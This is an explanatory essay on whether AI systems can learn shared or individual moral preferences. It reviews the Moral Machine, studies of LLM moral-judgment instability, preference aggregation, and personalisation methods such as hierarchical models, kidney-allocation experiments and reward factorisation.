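In a hypothetical group of 100 elderly people, each has a robot at home. When one of them skips her pills, the robot must decide whether to tell her daughter. Eighty of the people think it should, 20 think it should not, and none ever changes her mind. A model trained on their pooled answers predicts the majority view, so the robots always tell. The results after ten such occasions per person are as follows.

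| Residents' view | Residents | Decisions | Decisions they agree with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter should know | 80 | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| The daughter should not know | 20 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 100 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The figure would also be 80% if every resident wanted her daughter told eight times out of ten, say when the pills were important. The mistakes would then be spread evenly, and no resident would have much reason to think that the robot ignored her values. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could not tell the two populations apart.

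Collecting the same kind of judgment from a million more strangers would only make the estimate of 80% more precise. If the robots instead answered at random in proportion to opinion, telling the daughter 80% of the time, the minority would get its way on one occasion in five, but average accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. To do better for both groups, the model needs information about who the resident is or what she has said before.

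A split of 80 to 20 is not extreme. The EXOSOUL respondents split almost exactly this way over the roommate who showers daily during water rationing. If ten questions each split 80 to 20, and people's answers to them were independent, only about 11% of people (0.8 to the power of ten) would agree with the majority on all ten. Real answers are correlated, so the true share would probably be higher, but someone who always holds the average view may still be quite unusual.

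### What the Moral Machine found about shared norms

Delphi's data came largely from one country. The Moral Machine shows more broadly how far people agree, though on a much narrower subject. Awad and colleagues built it as a website where visitors chose between two outcomes for each unavoidable accident. In a dilemma reproduced in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, a self-driving car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, or hit a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The researchers varied who was at risk from one dilemma to the next so that they could estimate how much each characteristic mattered to people's choices.

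The website ran in ten languages, and *The Moral Machine experiment* reports that it collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* puts the number of participants at 2.3 million, which works out to about 17 decisions each. Participants had come across the website and chosen to take part, so even a sample this large may not represent their countries.

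Overall, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 responses and found three clusters. The western cluster covers mostly North America and Europe, the eastern cluster includes countries in East Asia and the Middle East with Confucian or Islamic backgrounds, and the southern cluster covers mainly Central and South America. The preference for saving the young, for example, was stronger in the southern cluster than in the eastern one.

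This is decent evidence that some norms are widely shared in their general direction, but also that people weigh them differently. A car or a care robot needs specific weights to make difficult decisions. Two countries can also have the same average judgment even though people within each country disagree. If 70% of respondents in every country gave the same answer, the averages would match, but the other 30% in each country would still dissent.

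The differences between individuals are harder to characterise. Nearly 492,000 participants supplied details such as age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and according to MIT News the researchers found no marked differences in moral preferences between these groups. This shows only that disagreement does not closely follow those categories, not that moral norms are universal. It also means that a personalised system could not infer much about a user's moral views from her age and income. It would need her own judgments, which other researchers have since tried to model from the same data.

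### How steady are newer models' verdicts?

General-purpose chatbots have largely taken over the role Delphi was built to study, and people now ask them for moral advice about their own lives. If a chatbot had learned a shared norm, its judgment should not depend much on how the user describes the situation.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had another model rewrite each post in eleven ways that kept the central conflict the same. Four language models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody was at fault. On a smaller set, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict. The table gives averages across the four models.

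| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post judged three times) | 8.3% |
| Minor details, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence added to sway the judgment | 10.8% |
| The narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

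Changing minor details affected the verdicts no more than asking the same question again, which counts in the models' favour. But nearly a quarter of the verdicts changed when the rewriting model turned "I" into "the main person", or kept the first person but removed the forum's style. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were among the least stable, and verdicts against the other party were the most stable.

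In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

The real figure may well be lower than 55%, because that estimate relies on another model to sort free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed only 66% of the time. People probably also react to how somebody tells a story, and a defensive tone may be a real clue to character. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Still, moving identical instructions from one place to another adds no moral information. Four models that reason at length before answering were not clearly steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts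 when the way of asking changed.

This instability is a problem for individual preferences as well as shared norms. If a chatbot disagrees with a user about a family quarrel, it may be following the majority or reacting to her phrasing, and she cannot easily tell which.

Some details ought to change a moral judgment, so sensitivity to context is not always a fault. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added three kinds of context. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

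The researchers put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, whose answers shifted in the same direction but for different reasons. Closeness shifted their answers most, by 12 points, and consequences least, by 8, whereas consequences had the strongest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where they did. This weakens the case for judging a model by its agreement with people on a fixed set of questions, as the Delphi team did in most of its tests. We also learn little about any one person from the study, because Sauter and Schirmer combined the human answers into a single average respondent.

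### Values written down by developers

Leading developers now set some of their models' norms themselves rather than leaving them all to what the models absorb from data. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on the models, and those instructions above the user's, though users can change many of the default settings.

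Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models since 2023. The first version borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Delphi team also used as a test. A much longer version from January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for its values, and adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Both companies use their documents in training. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replace human evaluators' judgments.

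In machine ethics terms, this makes today's chatbots hybrids, with written values added to extensive learning from examples. A company that writes its values down has chosen them, and cannot present them as simply what people think. Critics can also dispute specific published sentences, which they cannot do with a reward model's weights. But applying a document to every user makes it universal only in reach, and the company still has to show that its values are valid or widely accepted.

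### Who counts, and how

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from the bottom up, using many people's opinions, partly so that researchers would rely less on their own moral judgment, although they accept that this approach cannot remove that judgment entirely. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining opinions only moves the moral choices somewhere less visible. Somebody must still decide whose opinions to include, how to ask for them, how much weight to give each one and which procedure turns them into a decision.

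Delphi's history supports this. Its creators relied on datasets whose contributors were mostly American, and one of those datasets left out cases on which people disagreed. They added material specifically to counter prejudice, and for Delphi+ they chose which of the public's queries crowdworkers should correct. Most of these choices are easy to defend, but they are moral choices that affected the verdicts.

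The procedure matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Baum and Slavkovik use the example of a social media company deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it counts as good for protecting a naked child's dignity, neutral as regards its being in the public domain, and bad for the historical record. Leaving it up counts as bad, good and good on the same three points. If the company counts the points in favour, leaving the picture up has two and removing it has one. If any point against an option is enough to rule it out, the same ratings make neither option permissible.

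Combining people's rankings brings further difficulties. Suppose a resident, her daughter and her nurse each rank three values that her robot should respect:

- The resident puts autonomy first, then health, then privacy.
- The daughter puts health first, then privacy, then autonomy.
- The nurse puts privacy first, then autonomy, then health.

Two of the three rank autonomy above health, two rank health above privacy, and two rank privacy above autonomy. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no value ranks first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings, including majority voting, can always produce a consistent result while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may dictate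 every result. Designers therefore have to decide which condition to give up, and Baum and Slavkovik think the answer should depend on the kind of decision.

For personal devices, they draw on another economist, Amartya Sen, who held that some matters should be left to the individual regardless of what everyone else prefers. Their example is a person who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and wants her phone to block images of it. Deciding what her phone shows her by averaging over other users would violate her autonomy. Sen also proved that guaranteeing individuals this control can conflict with other reasonable conditions, including respect for unanimous preferences, so the guarantee cannot hold without exception.

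Letting the resident's ranking alone decide how her robot reminds her to take her pills removes the circular ranking that arises when her preferences are combined with her daughter's and the nurse's. Adopting that rule is as much a moral choice as adopting majority voting, and her daughter may well contest it when a missed pill means a night in hospital for both of them.

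## How much data one person's moral preferences require

To remind a resident about her pills in a way that reflects her own values, a robot must first find out what those values are. The third premise of the argument against learning is that one person supplies too little data for this. One person will answer only a limited number of questions, but the number a system needs depends on how many considerations it has to weigh, how consistently the person answers, and how much other people's answers reveal about hers. Researchers have studied all three factors, mostly by asking people which patient should get a kidney.

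### A model of one person's choices

Most of this research uses the logistic choice model, a version of a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person will choose option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · (xA − xB)

Here xA and xB are lists of numbers that describe the two options, with one number for each attribute. The list w holds the person's weight for each attribute, which is positive if the attribute counts in an option's favour and negative if it counts against it. The dot means that we multiply each difference between the options by its weight and add the results to get the score s. The rest of the formula, in which e is about 2.718, turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

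Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B would gain 10 years and did not drink. A respondent gives each extra decade a weight of 0.8 and each daily drink a weight of −0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.7, so P(A) is about 33%. She will probably choose B, but if researchers asked her the same question on many different days, she would choose A about one time in three.

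Nobody knows the weights in advance, so a computer searches for the ones that make the answers the person has given most probable, then uses them to predict her answers to new questions.

This is a crude picture of moral thinking. A drink counts the same whatever else is true of the patient, and the model can imitate an absolute rule only with a weight so large that nothing outweighs it. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) objects that adding up weighted considerations builds in a utilitarian view of how people decide and ignores how they deliberate. Still, the model makes the question of how much data is needed precise, because learning someone's preferences means estimating a known number of weights.

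### Why more weights need more answers

A single answer reveals little. If the respondent chooses a patient who would gain an extra decade of life but had one more drink a day, the decade probably matters more to her than the drink. We don't learn how much more, or how she regards patients with children. Each additional attribute adds a weight to estimate from her answers. In simple models like this one, the extra prediction error from imprecise weights is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of answers, so twice as many weights require about twice as many answers to keep that error the same.

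With too few answers, a model overfits, meaning it matches the accidents in the examples as well as the pattern behind them, and then predicts new cases badly. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how easily a weighted sum can fit answers that have no pattern. If a respondent decides every case by flipping a coin, some set of weights will still reproduce all her answers as long as she gives no more answers than there are weights and the questions are different enough. With twice as many answers as weights, the chance of a perfect fit is still one half. With three weights and 20 answers, it is below one in 2,700.

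The third premise is partly right. A large neural network has millions of weights, so if developers train one from scratch on a single person's 20 answers, it will almost certainly fit them. But countless other settings of the weights would fit those answers equally well and give different answers to the next question.

To get around the problem, designers can use a smaller model or penalise large weights during training, which favours simple patterns over intricate ones. They can also start from a pretrained network or use what other people have said.

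### Borrowing from other people

A hierarchical model estimates each person's values together with the group's, so that people with little data borrow from the group. In the simplest case, where each answer is a number, the estimate for one person is:

estimate = n/(n + k) × the person's mean + k/(n + k) × the group's mean

Here n is the number of answers she has given, and k is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The noise variance measures how much one person's answers scatter around her own long-run average, and the variance between people measures how much those averages differ. Statisticians call the result shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group average.

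For example, suppose researchers ask elderly people how firmly a robot should press them about a missed pill, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group's mean is 70. People's long-run averages have a variance of 100, so they typically lie about 10 points from the mean. Each person's answers also vary with mood and the wording of the question, and this variance is 1,000. Then k = 1,000/100 = 10. If one woman's first five answers average 50, her average gets 5/(5 + 10), or one third, of the weight, and the group's mean gets two thirds.

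| Answers she has given | Weight on her own answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 |
| 5 | 33% | 63 |
| 10 | 50% | 60 |
| 40 | 80% | 54 |
| 90 | 90% | 52 |

Blending gives a more accurate estimate for most people. An estimate that used only a person's own five answers would typically be off by about 14 points, while the blended estimate is typically off by about 8 across the group as a whole. The benefit shrinks as a person's true view gets further from the mean. It disappears at 20 points, and beyond that blending makes the estimate worse. If people's views follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 20 points of the mean and so benefit from blending.

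Five noisy answers are as likely to make the woman seem too lenient as too strict, but the blended estimate tends to err toward the group. Pooling needs less data from her because it relies on the group's answers, even where she may differ from the group.

Shrinkage can favour the majority less heavily than this. If people differed from one another as much as each person's own answers varied, k would be 1, and after five answers a person's own responses would get five sixths of the weight. The hardest case is a population in which nearly everyone agrees and a few people differ sharply. Because most people agree, k is large, and the few must give a great many answers before their estimates reflect their own views.

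### Tests on driving dilemmas

Richard Kim and colleagues were the first to try this on a large set of moral judgments, using data from the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They described each outcome by 18 features, such as whether the survivors were young, were doctors or were crossing legally. Each respondent had judged 13 dilemmas. The researchers fitted their model to the first eight judgments and used it to predict the other five.

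Eight answers cannot determine 18 weights, so the model also relied on other respondents' answers. It treated each person's weights as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average, and it estimated which weights tend to go together. If a respondent favoured infants, the model would probably estimate that she favoured pregnant women too, even if she had never faced a dilemma about them.

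Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that fitted each person separately. They fitted the models to eight answers from each respondent and increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. The hierarchical model's predictions steadily improved as respondents were added, but those of the separate models did not, because each used only one person's answers. With the larger groups, the hierarchical model was the most accurate of the four.

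The critic of learning also had to assume that knowing how others judge helps very little in learning how one person judges, which is false for these dilemmas. However, the comparison measures average accuracy, and because shrinkage pulls individual estimates toward the group average, respondents with ordinary views probably gained the most.

Sivill repeated the analysis on a German experiment in which people drove a simulated car towards unavoidable collisions. The 201 participants who finished each faced 24 test scenarios. The model used six features and predicted 82% of decisions. Sivill doubted that people's moral weights cluster closely around a group norm, and found that accuracy improved when the model allowed the weights to spread out more.

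Accuracy reached 85.5% when Sivill also used the drivers' ratings of general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". Sivill set the starting point for each driver's weights halfway between the group's average and that driver's own ratings. This is a promising way to save data, because a person can state in one answer a principle that a system might need many cases to infer. The gain varied a lot with how Sivill split the data, though, so people may differ in how closely they follow the principles they state.

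The same method worked less well on 20 varied dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as Sivill used more features to describe the dilemmas, up to seven, and then fell. With 11 features, the computation did not converge. Adding features captures more of what matters to people but eventually leaves too little data for each one.

Early results with deep learning were less encouraging. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) created virtual respondents whose weights roughly resembled those of Danish visitors to the Moral Machine. They trained a deep network on up to 2,000 of these respondents and compared it with a hierarchical model. The network did better when the respondents' weights followed a lopsided distribution instead of the bell curve the hierarchical model assumed.

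But the network learned only the group's moral preferences, so its predictions ignored individual differences. Wiedeman and colleagues tried training it further on eight answers from each individual, but found no significant improvement and dropped the step. Critics of deep learning would expect this result, although eight answers are very few for estimating 18 weights by any method, and the respondents were simulated. The researchers suggested combining a network that learns the group's pattern with a separate estimate of what each person's answers add.

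### Twenty answers about kidneys

The kidney experiment mentioned earlier, which John Dickerson and colleagues describe in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, was better suited to predicting individuals' choices. They used data from an earlier study in which 132 people each chose between two patients 40 times. The patients differed in age, number of dependents and drinking habits, with values chosen at random. For each respondent, the researchers used 20 decisions as examples and tried to predict the other 20. In one version respondents had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin.

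The researchers fitted a small decision tree and a small neural network to each person separately. The tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, was at most four questions deep. The network had two inner layers of 32 and 16 units. The researchers also tested eight large language models, first without examples and then with the person's 20 decisions in the prompt and an instruction to answer as that person would.

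| Model | Two options, no examples | Two options, 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
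| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Decision tree, one per person | – | 76.6% | – | 71.1% |
| Neural network, one per person | – | 82.4% | – | 76.1% |

In the two-option version, the examples helped four of the language models and hurt the other four, and the average change was close to zero. When the coin flip was allowed, the average gain was about one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, gaining about six and seven points in the two versions. Newer models may well make better use of the examples, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 18 points behind the small network in the two-option version. The 20 answers contained useful information that the language models mostly failed to extract from their prompts.

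The small network's success is a little surprising. It has roughly 700 or 800 weights and learned from only 20 answers, so judging by those numbers alone, it should overfit badly. The researchers penalized large weights during training, which probably helped, and the pattern was simple. The danger of overfitting therefore depends on how complicated a pattern the training allows, as well as on the number of weights.

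Dickerson and colleagues also trained small models on everyone's answers together, using 30 decisions from each person and testing on the other 10. With 3,960 training examples, the pooled network predicted 76.6% of the two-option decisions and 66.6% of those that allowed a coin flip. The personal networks did about six and ten percentage points better, respectively, with 20 examples each. The comparison is rough because the test questions differed, but it suggests that 20 answers from the person being predicted can be more useful than thousands from a crowd if the crowd-trained model has no information about who is answering.

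A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between patients described by eight attributes, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. They gave each participant 60 comparisons per session and analysed data from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Small networks trained for each participant made fewer errors than one language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers. However, that model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline.

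One person's answers can therefore be enough, but these tasks were unusually easy to learn. The logistic model had only three weights, one for each attribute, so 20 answers provided almost seven per weight. Keswani and colleagues needed more answers for their eight attributes. Networks they trained on one session, or about seven answers per attribute, initially had an error rate of around 14% for the steadiest participants and 24% for the least steady. At seven answers per weight, the Moral Machine model's 18 features would need about 126 answers.

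The number of answers needed grows much faster if the attributes interact. For instance, a person might care about a patient's drinking only if the patient has children. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, so a model with a weight for every attribute and every pair has 36 weights, and would need about 250 answers at the same number of answers per weight.

The researchers had also decided in advance which attributes mattered in the artificial cases and supplied them as numbers. A home robot would have to work out for itself whether, when a woman misses a pill, it matters that she has a visitor, that she slept badly or that her daughter rang in the morning. The test questions also could not show whether the weights apply to decisions that don't involve kidneys. Dickerson and colleagues accept that their results concern value judgments in simplified cases, and note that their respondents came mainly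 from Western, educated populations.

### How steady people's answers are

Even unlimited data would not make the predictions perfect, because a person sometimes answers the same question differently when asked again. Suppose she repeats her answer 85% of the time, and each answer has the same independent chance, e, of departing from her settled view. Two answers agree if both match her view or both depart from it, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.85, which makes e about 0.08. No system could therefore predict more than about 92% of her answers, even if it knew her settled view perfectly.

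The limit is lower if her wavering is concentrated in a few hard questions. Someone who never changes her mind on 70% of questions and chooses at random between two answers on the other 30% also gives the same answer 85% of the time when asked again, but no predictor could get more than 85% of her answers right. In both cases, the limit applies to predicting what she will say. A machine that averaged out her lapses might be closer to her settled view than some of her own answers are.

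Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer the same moral questions. They asked participants to make kidney decisions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the questions with the patients and attributes in a different order. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three to divide people. The researchers recorded how often each person gave whichever answer she chose more often. Keswani and colleagues later used the same measure, with six questions that ranged from easy to hard.

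| Study | People analysed | Attributes | Usual answer, easy questions | Usual answer, divisive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | 4 | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | 5 | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 8 | about 94% at best | about 80% at worst |

These percentages measure how often a person gives her usual answer, not how often two of her answers agree. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ more than 14% of the time, because either one could be the exception. The averages and spreads in the second study imply that two answers to the same divisive question would agree roughly 80% of the time. Someone who always predicted each person's usual answer would be right about 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive questions in that study, which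 is the limit on prediction accuracy.

This makes the small network's 82% in the kidney experiment look better. If those respondents wavered about as much as the people in these studies, no method could have predicted part of the remaining 18%.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six repeated questions, and some people's answers to the divisive questions were no more consistent than chance.

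Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. At first glance, a person's preferences match their own from another session only slightly better than they match a stranger's, which would leave little for a personalised system to learn.

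However, that comparison understates how distinctive people are. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those in the same-person comparison were fitted to only one session each and so were less precise. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers invented a respondent who always followed fixed rules. Models fitted to different sessions with this respondent agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the apparent inconsistency in real people may therefore come from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

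### Noise or a change of mind?

When a person changes her answer, she may have made a slip or changed her mind. If the change is noise, a system should average her old and new answers. If she has changed her mind, it should give the new answer more weight or drop the old one, since an average could describe a view she has never held.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds rather than 9 to 10. They were also less consistent when their own weights rated the two patients about equally, as the logistic model predicts for scores near zero. Some may have been indifferent, and an indifferent person can pick a different patient each time without any change in her values. The researchers point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

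To look for signs of a real change, Keswani and colleagues divided participants by whether they answered repeated questions consistently and whether the weights that best fitted their answers stayed similar between sessions. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were steady on both measures and the 153 who were unsteady on both. The personal networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. When the researchers trained networks on a single session, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse over time for three of the four training sessions they tried.

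Many of the steadier participants relied increasingly on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought or, just as plausibly, getting tired of reading about eight attributes 60 times a session. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of learning from choices.

Interviews give more direct evidence that some changes in people's answers are real changes of view. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which also concerns kidney decisions, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life. These people had noticed something they thought relevant, so a system would be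 wrong to treat their first answers as their settled values and the later ones as errors.

This makes it harder to set a fixed amount of data that would be enough. These studies all lasted about two weeks or less, and people's values may shift more over the years that they would own a robot. Old answers can go out of date while the system is still collecting new ones.

### Choosing better questions

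A system can reduce the number of answers it needs by choosing its questions well, a method called active learning. It gains little from asking a question whose answer is almost certain. When the system assigns one of two possible answers a 95% probability, the person's reply provides, on average, less than a third as much information as when the system assigns both answers equal probability.

In the ideal case, active learning needs very few questions. Suppose a robot only has to find out how much its user cares about autonomy relative to health, and the ratio lies between 0 and 8. It could ask about a case in which a ratio of 4 would make both options equally good, and the user's answer would rule out half the range. Five questions chosen this way, each halving the remaining range, would narrow it to a width of 0.25.

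But a single wrong answer can ruin this search. If the true ratio is 3 and she gets the first question wrong, the robot will search between 4 and 8 and never find it, unless it allows for error. Mistakes are also most likely on the most informative questions, because those are the ones in which the options seem nearly equal to her. Boerstler and colleagues point to this conflict between learning where a person draws the line and getting reliable answers.

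In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, active learning needed fewer questions than random selection when the simulated person's answers contained a little noise. It could do worse than random selection when her preferences took a number of questions to stabilize. Active learning also needed a suitable model of how she decides. If the system assumes that she adds up weighted factors when she follows a rule, it may choose questions that reveal little about her preferences.

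The obvious safeguard is to ask the important questions again on another day, as Boerstler and colleagues recommend for difficult, high-stakes decisions. But this adds back some of the questions that active learning eliminates. A robot that asked its user 60 questions about their values, twice each, would need more than a year to finish at two questions a week.

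## Language models adapted to one person

A robot that ran on a language model might need to ask its owner far fewer questions. Pretraining has already exposed the model to millions of quarrels, confessions and pieces of advice, so she would not have to teach it that a daughter's worry matters or that constant reminders can be humiliating. She would only have to show how much weight she gives to considerations the model can already recognise. This is the best reply to the claim that one person supplies too little data.

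The reply assumes that pretraining covers most moral considerations, which is plausible given how few examples Delphi's base model needed to learn common judgments. It also assumes that a person's views are related closely enough that some of them reveal the rest. If a woman's view on telling her daughter about a missed pill is unrelated to her other beliefs, the robot will have to ask her about it, no matter how much text its model has processed.

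### Descriptions, past answers and personal writings

The simplest way to adapt a model to one person is to describe that person in the prompt. The developer puts the description before the question and tells the model to answer as that person would. The network's weights stay the same, but the model predicts each word from all the text before it, so describing a devout and fiercely independent widow changes how probable each answer is.

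The description of the person can be a few demographic facts, a paragraph she wrote, or a value profile, which records how she ranks or weighs moral values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) prompts the model with a list of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and asks whether somebody's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes its profiles from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard psychological test, and adds a step that selects the values most relevant to the question.

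A profile like this leaves many questions unanswered. For example, "Privacy, 0.8" doesn't settle whether telling a daughter that her mother missed a pill invades the mother's privacy. The model has to fill in the answer, and it will probably use the one most people would give.

Developers can also put the person's past answers in the prompt and leave the model to find the pattern. In the kidney experiment, this barely improved most models' predictions, although small networks trained on the same 20 answers predicted well.

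Fine-tuning a language model on a person's own writings changes the model's weights. The developer collects her emails, posts or medical records and continues training the model to predict each next word in them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training on the medically relevant texts more times than on, say, her shopping history, so that they have more influence. An earlier model, fine-tuned on publications by three of these researchers, seemed to adopt their style and arguments. Other researchers trained a model on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and its answers to new questions closely resembled his own.

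Earp and colleagues recognise that a model could sound like Dennett without deciding as he would. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for learning a person's favourite phrases as much as their convictions, and most people's emails contain very little about medical decisions such as whether to be put on a ventilator. Some evidence also suggests that style matters little for prediction. In a study of interviews described below, replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered the accuracy of a model's predictions by less than one percentage point.

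### Learning a few personal weights

A fourth method, reward factorisation, modifies the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instead of one score for everybody, the network gives each possible reply several scores, and each user has her own weights for adding them up. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward for user i as:

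r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹ φ¹(x, y) + λ_i² φ²(x, y) + … + λ_i^J φ^J(x, y)

Here x is the request and y is a possible reply. Each φ is a component, shared by all users, that scores the reply in one respect. Each λ is the user's weight for that component, and J is the number of components. The superscripts are labels, not powers. The logistic formula from the kidney example converts the difference between two replies' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

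Suppose the reward has two components, respect for autonomy and protection of health. A reply that drops the subject of the pill scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and a reply that keeps persuading scores 0.3 and 0.8. For a user with weights of 2 and 1, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.4, so the probability that she prefers the first reply is about 65%. For a user with weights of 1 and 2, it is about 35%.

The method has four steps:

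1. Many users compare pairs of replies, and the developers record who made each choice.
2. The developers train a network to produce the components, while estimating weights for all those users.
3. For a new user, they freeze the components and estimate only her weights. The program chooses questions whose answers are hardest to predict from what it has learned about her.
4. The language model generates replies that score highly under her weights.

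Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough for the third step. In one comparison, 15 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones, and training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data. With 40 answers per user, using more than six components improved results only a little.

To test the method on real people, the researchers asked 28 volunteers to compare 30 pairs of replies each. They used the first 15 comparisons to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one reply came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), compared with the 50% expected if the adaptation made no difference.

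This is good evidence that a few answers can locate a person on a few shared dimensions, but those dimensions concerned style. They came from simulated users who preferred, for example, long or short replies, and GPT-4 gave the components labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The result does not show that six numbers would also capture someone's views on euthanasia.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that the approach is attractive for moral questions because people need only compare replies and don't have to be able to state their criteria. But personal weights can only rebalance components that the network has already learned from other people. If the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons relies on a consideration that none of the components reflects, no setting of her weights will represent it. More answers from her would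 not help unless the developers also retrained the components.

Later work tries to account for the uncertainty that remains after so few answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that earlier methods reduce each user to a single set of weights without estimating how far off it might be. A care robot would need that estimate to decide when to ask again. The paper's version of the formula requires weights that are not negative and sum to one, so it can represent someone who cares very little about a component but not someone who is against it.

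### Why agreement with the average says little

A model can seem adapted to one person when it only predicts how people in general would answer. In the invented example below, two women rate how wrong it would be for a robot to do each of four things, from 0 to 10. The model predicts the average answer of a large group for both women.

| Action | Anna | Ruth | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
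| Hitting her | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading her letters | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Telling her daughter about a missed pill | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Reminding her twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the four questions, the predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with Anna's answers and 0.97 with Ruth's, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations are high because nearly everyone thinks hitting is worse than reminding. The model does not distinguish between the two women on the question about the pill, where a personal answer matters most.

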